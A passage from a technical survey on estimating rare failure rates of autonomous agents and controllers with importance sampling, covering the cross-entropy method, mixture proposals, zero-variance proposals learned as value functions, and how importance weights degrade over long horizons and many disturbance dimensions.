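Estimation needs the weights in step 4, but much of the recent literature on the cross-entropy method leaves them out. As an optimiser, the method searches for the single best input, so it refits to the top runs with equal weight. *Follow the Winners* (2026) adapts this version to fine-tune models by reinforcement learning, and *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) uses the method as an optimiser to plan control inputs. If the gust tester refits to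 failing runs without weights, 0.824 becomes 0.845, then 0.863, and the value keeps rising towards 1, where the proposal produces only gusts and misses most of the failure probability.

### When adapting the proposal biases the estimate

The fitted proposal depends on earlier random runs, but the estimate is still unbiased if the tester freezes the proposal and draws a fixed number of fresh runs from it. For any θ the fitting produces, the weighted average of the fresh runs has mean μ, provided q_θ gives positive probability to every possible failing run. Since this holds for each θ, it also holds on average over all of them. A bad fit therefore only makes the estimate less precise.

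The tester can also include runs from earlier rounds with their own weights, as with an adversary that adapts between runs. Given the earlier rounds, each round's estimate has expected value μ, so a weighted average over all rounds does too, provided the tester fixes the number of runs and each round's share beforehand.

Pooling the rounds can make the estimate much less precise, even if it stays unbiased. Suppose the gust tester averages all three rounds in the table, with 1,000 runs in each. In 997 out of 1,000 repetitions, the first round will contain no failure, so it contributes zero and lowers the average by a third. In the other three repetitions, it contributes a value hundreds of times too high, which makes the pooled estimate correct on average. The pooled estimate has a relative error of about 620 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the third round alone. It's better to decide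 in advance to discard the fitting rounds.

Picking which round to report by its result biases the reported failure rate. If ten rounds each give an estimate with a relative error of 10 per cent and the tester reports the lowest, the reported rate is about 15 per cent too low on average.

Stopping once the estimate looks precise has a similar but easily overlooked effect. For example, a proposal might make every run fail, while half of the true failure probability μ comes from a kind of failure that appears in only one run in a hundred. Each of those rare failures has a weight of 50μ, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.5μ. The tester looks at the first 20 runs, stops if all the weights are equal and otherwise continues to 1,000. In 82 per cent of cases, the rare kind doesn't appear in the first 20 runs, so the tester stops and reports about half the true rate. The average estimate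 is about 60 per cent of μ, whereas always using 20 runs or always using 1,000 would give an unbiased estimate.

### Aircraft encounters and highway driving

Aircraft collision avoidance was an early application of the cross-entropy method to autonomous systems. Corso and colleagues credit Kim and Kochenderfer with using it there in 2016, with proposal families that allow an exact refit. Each simulated run is an encounter between aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of the airspace, and the proposal favours encounters likely to end in a near mid-air collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, says that a good proposal can be hard to choose and recommends the cross-entropy method as a systematic way to adapt one.

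O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They built a photorealistic simulator of about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, and put six cars on it. One was the agent, either a policy that drove by lidar (laser range-finding) or one that steered from rendered camera images. The other five were part of the disturbances.

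To make those five drive like people, the researchers trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in NGSim, a public set of highway recordings from the US Department of Transportation. They then fitted a normal distribution to the networks' weights, so that each draw gave a slightly different model of a human driver. Each simulated run began with a draw of 404 network weights and the positions, headings and speeds of the cars, so the proposal had more than 400 dimensions.

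Each run's score was its smallest time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their current speed and heading. For the lidar policy, the researchers ran 100 fitting rounds of 5,000 runs each with ρ = 0.01, and aimed at runs that scored 0.14 seconds or less. They kept the proposal from the round whose most dangerous 1 per cent of runs had the lowest scores. They then froze it and drew 100,000 new runs from it for the estimate, so this selection did not bias the result.

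They describe the result as a 2- to 20-fold acceleration over plain Monte Carlo, meaning that the proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs. For the lidar policy, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold and ρ. The table gives their estimates at ρ = 0.01 with standard errors, in dangerous runs per million.

| Time-to-collision at most | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
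|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

With the same number of runs, the standard error is about half that of plain simulation at 0.15 seconds but no lower at 0.20 seconds.

The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used for fitting. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy method. The method did better on the camera policy because fitting the proposal took only 20,000 runs, followed by a final batch of 50,000. At the strictest threshold for that policy, the estimate was 59 ± 18 per million. If that is the true rate, 70,000 plain runs would have had a standard error of 29 per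 million, so the method reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.5, even counting the fitting runs.

The gain was modest partly because the events were not very rare by the standards of this field, and the method's advantage grows with rarity. O'Kelly and colleagues also limited the gain by keeping the proposal close to the nominal model, letting the average of each network weight move by at most 0.01. They did this partly to keep the simulated drivers realistic and partly because importance weights become unstable when a proposal differs from p in hundreds of dimensions. Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, warn that this instability can make the method's estimates unreliable in high dimensions.

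The proposal family was also limited because it sampled each car's starting position, heading and speed independently. The fitted proposal boxed the agent in and made the cars behind it 20 per cent faster, but it couldn't represent the fact that a fast car behind is dangerous mainly when the car in front is slow.

The proposal may also have missed some failures, which would tend to make its estimates too low. In seven of the eight comparisons O'Kelly and colleagues report for the two policies, the cross-entropy estimate is below the plain one, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks because neighbouring thresholds share the same runs.

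One possible cause is that the fit cut the variance of the starting conditions to about half its nominal value. The nominal starting conditions followed a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve on a limited range, with both parameters equal to 2. A symmetric Beta distribution with half that variance has both parameters equal to 4.5. If starts near the ends of the range can lead to failure, parameters above 4 make the variance of the failure-rate estimate infinite, because the proposal draws those starts too rarely.

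The estimated rate is also a rate of low time-to-collision scores, which only approximates the accident rate. The researchers measured time-to-collision from the centre of the agent's car, so it is above zero even in a crash, and sideswipes get lower (more dangerous) scores than front or rear collisions. In their example videos, one crash scored 0.56 seconds and one run without a crash scored 0.23. Fitting the proposal to low scores therefore makes it good at producing sideswipes, whether or not those make up most of the accidents.

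### Two ways of failing and a proposal with one peak

Most of the convenient proposal families have a single peak, which is a problem when an agent can fail in several unrelated ways. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability* (2016) illustrates four likely collision modes for one airplane following one planned path.

The fit can go wrong with only two failure modes. Suppose an agent fails in a strong crosswind from either side. The wind x has a standard normal distribution under p, and the agent fails if x is above 4 or below −4, so the failure probability μ is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The tester uses normal proposals with an adjustable mean and a fixed standard deviation of 1. The mean of the best-fitting proposal is the average wind over all failing runs, which is zero because the two sides cancel. An exact fit would therefore return the nominal model p and gain nothing over sampling from p directly.

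With a finite number of runs, the result is worse. The first round has 1,000 runs, and the tester keeps the ten with the strongest wind, all beyond about 2.6 in one direction or the other. If seven come from the right and three from the left, the mean moves to about 1.2. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, happens about a third of the time.

Under the new proposal, a wind beyond 2.6 from the left occurs about once in 10,000 runs, so the next round's ten most dangerous runs will almost certainly all come from the right. The proposal's mean ends up near 4.2, where a failure from the left has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The estimate is unbiased in theory, but a final batch of 1,000 runs will almost always give about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true rate, with an apparent relative error of 7 per cent.

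A mixture proposal can cover both sides. The tester draws half of the runs from a normal distribution centred at 4.2, written q_R, and half from one centred at −4.2, written q_L. Every run then gets the same kind of weight, whichever half it came from:

w(τ) = p(τ) / (½ q_R(τ) + ½ q_L(τ)).

This is the deterministic-mixture weight, where "deterministic" means that the number of runs from each component is fixed. Averaging over the two halves multiplies each failing run's weight by ½ q_R + ½ q_L. This cancels the denominator and leaves p(τ), which sums to μ over all failing runs. With more components or unequal shares, the denominator is the sum of each component's density times its share of the runs. About 450 runs now give a relative error of 10 per cent for the full failure rate, compared with 1.6 million for plain Monte Carlo.

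The tester could instead weight each run using only the component that generated it, p/q_R or p/q_L. This is also unbiased, since each component gives some probability to every wind, but each half of the sample then becomes a separate estimate of all of μ. In practice, each half gives only its own side's 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the average is again half the true rate, even though the sample contains plenty of failures from both sides.

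All components should be frozen before the final runs. If a later component depends on earlier runs and also appears in the denominator of those runs' weights, a run's outcome affects its own weight, and the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies.

Fitting a mixture is harder than fitting a single peak, because the tester doesn't know which component should account for which failure. Cao and Choe use expectation-maximisation, which divides each run among the components in proportion to how well each one fits it, then refits the components, and repeats. Their method is for simulators whose outcome is random even when the input is fixed, as in the tests by Uesato and colleagues. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) fits several proposals separately and combines them with deterministic-mixture weights.

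A mixture helps only with failures that some run has come close to. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, warn that the cross-entropy method can settle on small regions and neglect other significant ones, causing errors that may reach many orders of magnitude. Larger first rounds and several fits from different starting points make this less likely. A defensive share of nominal runs helps little if the neglected failures are very rare, because those runs will seldom include one.

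Recent work using the cross-entropy method for estimation has tended to study structures rather than agents. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) estimates how often an engineering system fails by fitting mixtures through a series of increasingly rare intermediate regions. No cross-entropy estimate of a learned controller's failure rate appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), which also minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence but lets the disturbance probabilities depend on the current state, as they do at position 1 in the gust agent's failing runs.

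## The zero-variance proposal and learning it as a value function

The swapped gusts and the fitted value of 0.824 both leave some error because they use the same gust probability at every position. A proposal that depends on the current state can remove the error completely.

### The ideal proposal, one step at a time

Suppose the agent is in state s, and a disturbance a with nominal probability p(a|s) would take it to state s′. Among the runs that go on to fail from s, Bayes' rule gives the share that begin with a:

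q*(a|s) = p(a|s) · h(s′)/h(s).

The numerator is the chance of drawing disturbance a and failing later, and the denominator is the chance of failing at all. The probabilities add up to 1 because h(s) is the average of h(s′) under the nominal model. Drawing every disturbance with these probabilities produces the failure-conditioned distribution without listing the failing trajectories. The state has to contain everything that affects the future, including the time left if runs have a time limit.

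In the gust example, h(2)/h(1) = 15/3 = 5, so the ideal gust probability at position 1 is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. It is 0.2 × 63/15 = 0.84 at position 2 and about 0.81 at position 3, then settles towards 0.8. The swapped gusts were therefore almost ideal except near the bottom.

Each step now has the weight p/q* = h(s)/h(s′). Over a run that visits s₀, s₁ and so on up to a failure at s_T, the product is

h(s₀)/h(s₁) · h(s₁)/h(s₂) · … · h(s_{T−1})/h(s_T) = h(s₀)/h(s_T).

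All the intermediate terms cancel. Since h is 1 at failure, every run has the weight h(s₀), which is μ, so the variance is zero. Detours don't change the weight. For example, going from position 1 to 2 multiplies it by 0.2/1.0 = 1/5, and dropping back multiplies it by 0.8/0.16 = 5.

Like the failure-conditioned distribution, this proposal requires the unknown μ, and it also requires h at every other state a run might visit. But *Effective Approximation of Zero-Variance Simulation in a Reliability Setting* (2007) points out that, because the formula gives the proposal exactly in terms of a value function, we can approximate the proposal by approximating that function.

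### What an approximate h costs

Let v be a guess at h, with v = 1 at failure. The tester draws each disturbance with probability

q(a|s) = p(a|s) · v(s′)/Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ p(a|s) · v(s′).

Dividing by Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If v were exact, Z(s) would equal v(s). The difference Z(s) − v(s) is called the Bellman residual, after the equation that h satisfies, and the ratio b(s) = Z(s)/v(s) determines the weight of a failing run:

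w(τ) = v(s₀) · b(s₀) · b(s₁) · … · b(s_{T−1}).

If b is 1 at every state the run visits, the weight is constant and we recover the earlier result. Otherwise the errors multiply. If b is between 0.99 and 1.01 at every step, the product over 20 steps lies between 0.82 and 1.22, but over 1,000 steps it could in principle reach 21,000. Errors partly cancel when their signs are random, but not when the guess is off in the same direction along a whole stretch of states.

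The table shows four guesses for v in the gust example. Each sets v to zero at recovery, so every run fails.

| Guess v(s) | Value at the start | Steps per run | Runs for 10 per cent relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact h | 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 1 |
| 4ˢ⁻¹⁰ | 3.81 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 2 |
| 0.2¹⁰⁻ˢ, the most likely path | 5.12 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 | 59 |
| s/10, the distance covered | 0.1 | 10,100 | about 223,000 |

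The second guess gives the swapped gusts, except that the gust at position 1 is certain, and this change reduces the number of runs needed from 34 to 2. The third guess still does well, although it is too low by a factor of 5.6 at the start. The last guess rises steadily from recovery to failure, but it pushes the agent upwards so weakly that a run takes thousands of steps to fail. For the same precision, it needs about 40 times as many simulated steps as plain Monte Carlo.

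The proposal depends only on the ratio of v between neighbouring states, so multiplying v by a constant everywhere, including at failure, leaves it unchanged. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2008), in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting*, relied on this when they estimated how often a repairable system breaks down. Their system had three types of component and failed when fewer than two of any type were working. Their guess for v was the combined probability of three simple paths, in each of which one type of component keeps failing and nothing gets repaired.

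With 12 components of each type and very rare component failures, the system's failure probability was 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸. The guess for the starting state was too low by a factor of 11, yet the measured variance implies that about 92 runs would give a relative error of 10 per cent. A standard heuristic that only makes component failures more frequent gave an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ after about a million runs. When component failures were more common, many paths that included repairs contributed to the total, so the guess was too low by different factors in different states. The system's failure probability was then much higher, at 6 × 10⁻⁸, but the same precision would have taken about 4.4 million runs, still some 400 times fewer than plain simulation would need.

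These errors in v do not bias the estimate, as long as the weights use the actual sampling probabilities and v is positive wherever failure is still possible. Learned methods usually set a minimum sampling probability so that they can sample every path to failure.

### Solving for h, or learning it one step at a time

On a small state space, dynamic programming finds h by solving the equation that links each state to its successors. The gust example has nine unknowns and nine equations. A tester who can solve them exactly doesn't need simulation, because h(s₀) is the failure probability. Dynamic programming helps with proposals when it solves a simplified problem, for instance on a coarse grid. The tester then runs the real simulator with exact weights, so the grid's errors reduce precision but don't cause bias. Corso and colleagues mention earlier dynamic-programming methods for aircraft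 conflicts and driving, and note that they don't scale to larger state spaces. A grid with 20 cells for each of ten state variables has about 10¹³ cells.

An alternative is to compute an estimate v of h from weighted runs, build a proposal from v, and repeat. A better v lowers the variance of the next round, which in turn gives a better v. Meester (2018) proved in *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* that the natural algorithm of this kind converges exponentially fast for a broad class of Markov chain problems. But the basic version has to simulate many complete runs from every state in every round, and each run's weight is a long product.

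Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja (2006), in *Adaptive importance sampling technique for markov chains using stochastic approximation*, avoided these products by updating after each single step. In the notation used here, when disturbance a takes the agent from s to s′, their algorithm makes two changes:

v(s) ← (1 − α) · v(s) + α · (p(a|s)/q(a|s)) · v(s′)

q(a|s) ← max(p(a|s) · v(s′)/v(s), δ), then rescale the probabilities at s so that they add up to 1.

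Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and δ is the floor. The value is 1 at failure and 0 at recovery. The first rule works under any proposal because the average of (p/q) · v(s′) under q is the average of v(s′) under p. The current proposal affects how noisy the updates are, but not their average.

The algorithm can start with a proposal that produces no failures. Suppose every position in the gust example starts with v = 0.1 and the simulator starts with the nominal probabilities. The first calm step at position 1 leads to recovery, where v is zero, so the second rule cuts the probability of that step to the floor. Runs then rarely end in recovery. The agent visits the low positions most, so their values fall first. The higher positions still have v = 0.1, which makes gusts more likely. This continues until the agent reaches position 10.

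If the learning rate shrinks slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite, v converges to h, and q converges to the ideal proposal with every probability below δ raised to δ. With a constant learning rate, v keeps fluctuating around h. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a separate stored value for each.

Ahamed and colleagues tested the algorithm on two queues in series, estimating the probability that the total number of customers reaches N before the system empties. For N = 12 the probability is 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹, and the algorithm found it in under half a second on a 2 GHz Pentium, starting from the nominal model. For N = 150 it took about ten minutes to reach the correct value of 2.19 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹. A basic cross-entropy method with separate probabilities for each state, also starting from the nominal model, made no progress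 in two hours at N = 12, because it learned only from runs that reached N and none did. The comparison left out the refinements that let cross-entropy handle larger networks.

The reported estimate was the learned value at the starting state, not a weighted average over runs from a frozen proposal, and such an estimate can be wrong without any visible sign. For N = 25, where the true probability is 2.87 × 10⁻²⁵, learning rates from 0.2 to 0.7 gave the right answer to three digits. A learning rate of 0.1 was too slow for the 300,000 steps allowed and gave 4.15 × 10⁻²⁵, about 45 per cent too high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of less than 1 per cent either way. The interval measured only the spread across 200 repetitions of the algorithm, which all had the same bias. Using the learned v only to build a proposal, and then drawing fresh weighted runs, would have avoided the problem.

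### Accelerated Policy Evaluation

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies these two rules to trained agents. Its method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation, keeps the agent fixed and lets an adversary choose the disturbances. The tester must know the nominal probabilities of those disturbances. For a deterministic agent, the value update is the same as before, but the adversary now also observes the agent's action.

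Xu and colleagues give a convergence theorem, modelled on the one from 2006, for a finite number of states and actions. In a small grid world with a failure rate near 4 in 1,000, the method settled after 552 runs on average, compared with about 19,300 for plain simulation.

A table can't list every continuous state, so the larger version uses two learned models. It represents v with a Gaussian process, which predicts by interpolating between stored examples, and q with a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes simple random numbers into a complicated distribution with a computable density. The theorem doesn't cover this version. It also needed practical additions, such as a starting proposal with extra-wide disturbances when failures were very rare, and a rule that credits a failure to all the steps before it.

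The hardest test was a car turning left at an intersection while another car, controlled by the adversary, approached. The agent followed its lane at constant speed, and the true crash rate was 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. After about 1,000 runs, three quarters of runs ended in a crash, which is an excellent result for a failure search.

The estimates are much less convincing. Over five repetitions, they averaged 2.78 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 2.88 × 10⁻⁶, for a failure rate of 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. Their typical error, combining bias and spread, was 3.07 × 10⁻⁶, so always estimating zero would have been more accurate. On a simulated lunar lander with a failure rate of 1.3 × 10⁻³, the typical error was about the size of the rate and three times the error of plain Monte Carlo.

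The method again outputs the learned value at the start. Because the flow's density is computable, the tester could instead freeze the adversary and weight a fresh batch of runs. With three quarters of the runs crashing, the batch could be small. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how well the adversary covers the different ways of crashing. In the same tests, a cross-entropy method on a discretised version of the problem produced more crashes than the Gaussian-process version at both intersections, but its estimates were close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had concentrated on only some of the failure modes.

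### Policy gradients and action values

Corso and colleagues kept the weighted average as the final estimate and used reinforcement learning only to find the proposal. Both of their algorithms raise the failure threshold gradually, as the cross-entropy method does.

The policy-gradient algorithm is a cross-entropy fit in which a neural network outputs the disturbance probabilities for each state. After each batch of runs, it moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

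Σᵢ 1[τᵢ fails] · w(τᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ ln q_θ(aₜ|sₜ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The update makes the disturbances in failing runs more likely, in proportion to the weight of the run. It never estimates h, and it doesn't require the next state to be a fixed function of the disturbance. But each weight is a product over the whole run, which makes the updates noisy.

The value-based algorithm learns Q(s, a), the probability of eventual failure after disturbance a in state s. For a step that ends the run, the target is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise. For any other step, the target is the average of Q at the next state over all disturbances, each weighted by its nominal probability. The proposal follows from

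q*(a|s) = p(a|s) · Q(s, a)/h(s),

where h(s) is the nominal average of Q(s, a). This is the zero-variance formula again, but the tester doesn't have to know where each disturbance leads before drawing one. If there are only a few possible disturbances, the algorithm computes the proposal directly. If they are continuous, it fits a normal distribution to it.

The formula assumes that the score defining failure arrives only at the end of a run and that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and the disturbance. The tester can always satisfy the first assumption by adding a running total to the state. If other randomness remains, the second assumption fails, Q averages over that randomness, and the variance is no longer zero. For example, in a run with a single disturbance a that leads to failure with probability f(a), the formula draws a in proportion to p · f, but the best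 choice in Uesato and colleagues' analysis of starting conditions is p · √f.

The test was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a simple controller balances upright while random torques push on it. Each run lasted 20 steps, or one second, and the rod could fall to the left or right. In one version, the torque took one of five values, the strongest push in each direction had a probability of 0.016, and the failure rate was 2.53 × 10⁻⁵. In the other, the torque followed a normal distribution and the failure rate was 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. Each method had 50,000 runs, including those it used for learning, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates as a fraction of the true rate.

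| Method | Discrete, one proposal | Discrete, four proposals | Continuous, one proposal | Continuous, two proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.99 | – | 1.03 | – |
| Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Value-based | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Letting the proposal depend on the state clearly helped when the torques were discrete. The best result, 0.11, may understate the method's accuracy, because the "true" rates are themselves estimates from 5 million plain runs. At these rates, those runs contain about 127 and 98 failures, which gives relative errors of 9 and 10 per cent. In the 0.11 case, all ten estimates were above the reference rate and differed from one another by only about 5 per cent, which is consistent with the reference rate being too low by chance.

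With continuous torques and a single proposal, the policy-gradient method's estimates were 51 per cent too low on average, and the errors of its ten estimates had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. It had found only one of the two directions in which the rod can fall. A proposal that depends on the state can still miss one, because the ideal proposal favours strong pushes to either side when the rod is upright, and a normal distribution has only one peak. With five discrete torques, the proposal can give each torque any probability, so a single proposal could cover both sides.

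When the policy-gradient algorithm used two proposals, combined with deterministic-mixture weights, it learned one side with each. The value-based algorithm benefited less. Corso and colleagues think this is probably because it reused a shared store of old runs, which pushed each of its proposals toward covering both sides.

A further reason may be that the value-based algorithm minimises squared errors in Q, while the proposal depends on ratios. If the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the network outputs 10⁻⁴, the squared error is only about 10⁻⁸, but the probability used in the proposal is a hundred times too high. Corso and colleagues had a similar problem when they subtracted a learned estimate of the failure probability to reduce noise in the policy gradient. This made the results worse, and they suggested that values this small are hard for a network to represent.

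The pendulum has one torque per step. Both algorithms failed in initial experiments with high-dimensional disturbances, and Corso and colleagues suggested that the proposals would need to be more flexible than simple normal distributions.

### The logarithm of h as a control cost

Working with −ln h instead of h puts the values on a manageable scale. In the gust example it runs from 12.8 at the start to 0 at failure. It also turns the search for a proposal into a problem of stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a random system at the lowest expected cost. The equation for h becomes

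−ln h(s) = min over q of Σ q(a|s) · [ln(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) − ln h(s′)].

The first term in the brackets is the penalty for departing from the nominal model, and the second is the penalty still to come, which is infinite if the run recovers. The minimum occurs at q*, so the zero-variance proposal is the adversary that always causes a failure while departing as little as possible from the nominal probabilities. Its total expected penalty is −ln μ. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms already optimise a similar objective, since they penalise an agent for straying from a reference policy.

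Of all proposals that always end in failure, the zero-variance proposal has the smallest KL divergence from the original path distribution, 12.8. A proposal with a gust at every step has a divergence of 9 · ln 5 = 14.5. For any such proposal, e^(−divergence) is a lower bound on the failure rate. With a gust at every step, the bound is 5.12 × 10⁻⁷, the probability of the straight path.

A low cost is poor evidence that the proposal covers every failure mode. The cost exceeds its minimum by D(q ‖ q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from the one the cross-entropy method minimises. Suppose an agent has two equally likely failure modes, and the adversary reproduces one perfectly but never causes the other. The estimate is then half the true rate, but the excess cost is only ln 2, or about 0.7, which is easy to overlook in a total of 12.8. The divergence that the cross-entropy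 method minimises, D(q* ‖ q), would be infinite.

In continuous time, when random noise moves the state in small increments, the ideal proposal keeps the size of the noise and adds a push towards failure. In one dimension, with noise of strength σ, the push is σ² times the slope of ln h. Mathematicians call this change of probabilities Doob's h-transform. For events that depend on the state at a fixed final time, *A Short Report on Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation in Diffusions* (2025) shows that finding the best proposal is equivalent to finding the best push. The push is a feedback control because it depends on the current state. An older paper, *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent markov chains*, also uses control terms to explain why a fixed change of probabilities, an "open-loop" control, is not always the most efficient, even as events become ever rarer.

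Recent work trains neural networks to find this control. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) introduces a training objective called Value Matching, which is related to the reinforcement-learning algorithm Soft Actor-Critic. The paper covers events defined by when a system first reaches a set of states, which earlier neural methods for rare events had mostly left out. Agent failures usually have this form, since a run ends when the agent crashes or falls.

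*Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) compares two ways of rewriting the problem, one using the logarithm and the other the square root. Both have a zero-variance solution, and the paper proves that repeatedly improving the control converges to the best one in both cases. But in a high-dimensional numerical test, both converged to a biased estimate of the probability of reaching one region before another, which is h. The test problem was symmetrical, and the paper calls it simple. The methods are designed to take the probability directly from the learned solution without reweighting, so they lack the correction that keeps an estimate unbiased when the learned control is imperfect.

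Path-integral methods compute the control from simulated trajectories, without training. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) uses one to steer mobile robots while keeping their failure probability below a set limit. The method simulates many uncontrolled trajectories and combines them into the best control for the current state. This works well for designing a controller because most of those trajectories carry information about the objective. When the method is used to build a rare-event proposal, the same formula gives h(s) as the share of uncontrolled runs from s that fail, which is plain Monte Carlo repeated at every state the run visits. A path integral would reduce the computation only if the tester drew the trajectories from an already good proposal and reweighted them.

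## How importance weights behave over long horizons and many disturbance dimensions

A trajectory's importance weight is the product of the ratios p/q for each disturbance, so its logarithm is a sum that varies more in longer runs. The average weight over all runs from the proposal is still exactly 1 at any length. Most long runs therefore have weights close to zero, and a few very rare runs with very large weights keep the average at 1.

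Suppose all disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To make strong disturbances more common, the tester widens each one by 20 per cent, to a standard deviation of σ = 1.2. For a single disturbance, the average squared weight (its second moment) is

∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx = σ²/√(2σ² − 1) = 1.44/√1.88 ≈ 1.05.

That looks harmless, but for independent disturbances these averages multiply.

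| Number of disturbances | Typical weight (geometric mean) | Average squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Each row is for a total number of disturbances, which is the number of steps times the number of disturbances per step, so the last row applies both to a run of 1,000 steps with one disturbance each and to a run of 200 steps with five each.

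Widening the distribution of a disturbance can increase the estimate's variance even if that disturbance doesn't affect the outcome. If an agent fails only because of a sensor error at the start, and the tester also widens the distributions of 1,000 later disturbances that make no difference, the average squared contribution of a run is 2 × 10²¹ times what it would be without the extra widening.

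### Where high-dimensional samples lie

The same effect is visible geometrically if we treat the 1,000 disturbances of a run as one point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Under the nominal model, the point's distance from the origin is about 31.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes this region as a very thin shell far from the origin. After the widening, the distance is about 37.9, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The gap between the two shells is more than seven times either standard deviation, so the tester almost never draws a run that resembles normal operation.

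Structural engineers ran into this problem early because a building under random loads can have thousands of random inputs. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, credit Au and Beck's *Importance sampling in high dimensions* (2003) with pointing out the problem. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, studied where Gaussian samples lie in the whole space and inside the failure region to explain how several reliability methods perform.

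High dimension alone doesn't make the weights unreliable. Suppose the agent fails when one combination of the 1,000 disturbances, scaled to have standard deviation 1, exceeds 4. The tester shifts the mean of that combination to 4.2 and leaves everything else nominal. The densities along the other 999 directions cancel in the weight, so about 450 runs give a relative error of 10 per cent, the same as with a single disturbance.

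### How many runs a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general rule. When estimating a rare event, the required number of runs is roughly

exp(D(q* ‖ q)),

where D(q* ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failure-conditioned distribution to the proposal, the quantity that the cross-entropy method minimises. Far fewer runs usually give an estimate that is too low, and far more give a good one.

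The divergence of a whole run is the sum of the divergences at its steps, each averaged over the states that failing runs visit. An average divergence of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, which multiplies the required sample by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Each widened disturbance that plays no part in the failure adds about 0.03 to the divergence, which multiplies the required sample by 1.8 for 20 such disturbances, 370 for 200 and 7 × 10¹² for 1,000.

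These factors are smaller than the ones in the table. Runs so rare that they hardly affect a typical estimate can dominate the average squared weight, and Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that choosing the number of runs based on variance often gives a much larger number than good performance requires. Sanz-Alonso (2016) derived minimum sample sizes from both measures in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*.

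It is easy to use the wrong divergence here. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A tester might simulate a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The divergence from ordinary fair-coin sequences to this proposal is 51, which suggests 10²² simulated sequences. But the divergence from the sequences that do have at least 90 heads is only 1.65, and e¹·⁶⁵ is about 5. In fact, about 510 simulated sequences bring the relative error to 10 per cent. (The 2015 version of Chatterjee and Diaconis's paper gives 1.7 × 10²⁸ for this example, apparently because of a sign error.)

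The formula is only a rough guide to the number of runs needed. The upper bound on the average error contains the term e^(−t/4), where t is the logarithm of the ratio between the number of runs the tester uses and the number the formula gives. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes 10,000 times as many runs as the formula gives. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that their bounds may not be tight, so the formula is better for predicting how the required number of runs grows than for deciding how many to use.

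The relative weight of a failing run τ is p(τ)/(μ · q(τ)), where μ is the true failure rate. Beh and colleagues found that the estimate converges to μ if and only if this weight becomes negligible compared with the number of simulated runs N, for all but a vanishing share of failures drawn from the nominal model. In other words, a typical failure must not noticeably shift the estimate on its own.

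They also proved that the share of runs that fail under the proposal is at least e^(−D), where D is the same divergence. A proposal that rarely causes failures is therefore a bad one, because its divergence must be large. But a proposal can cause failures all the time and still have a huge divergence.

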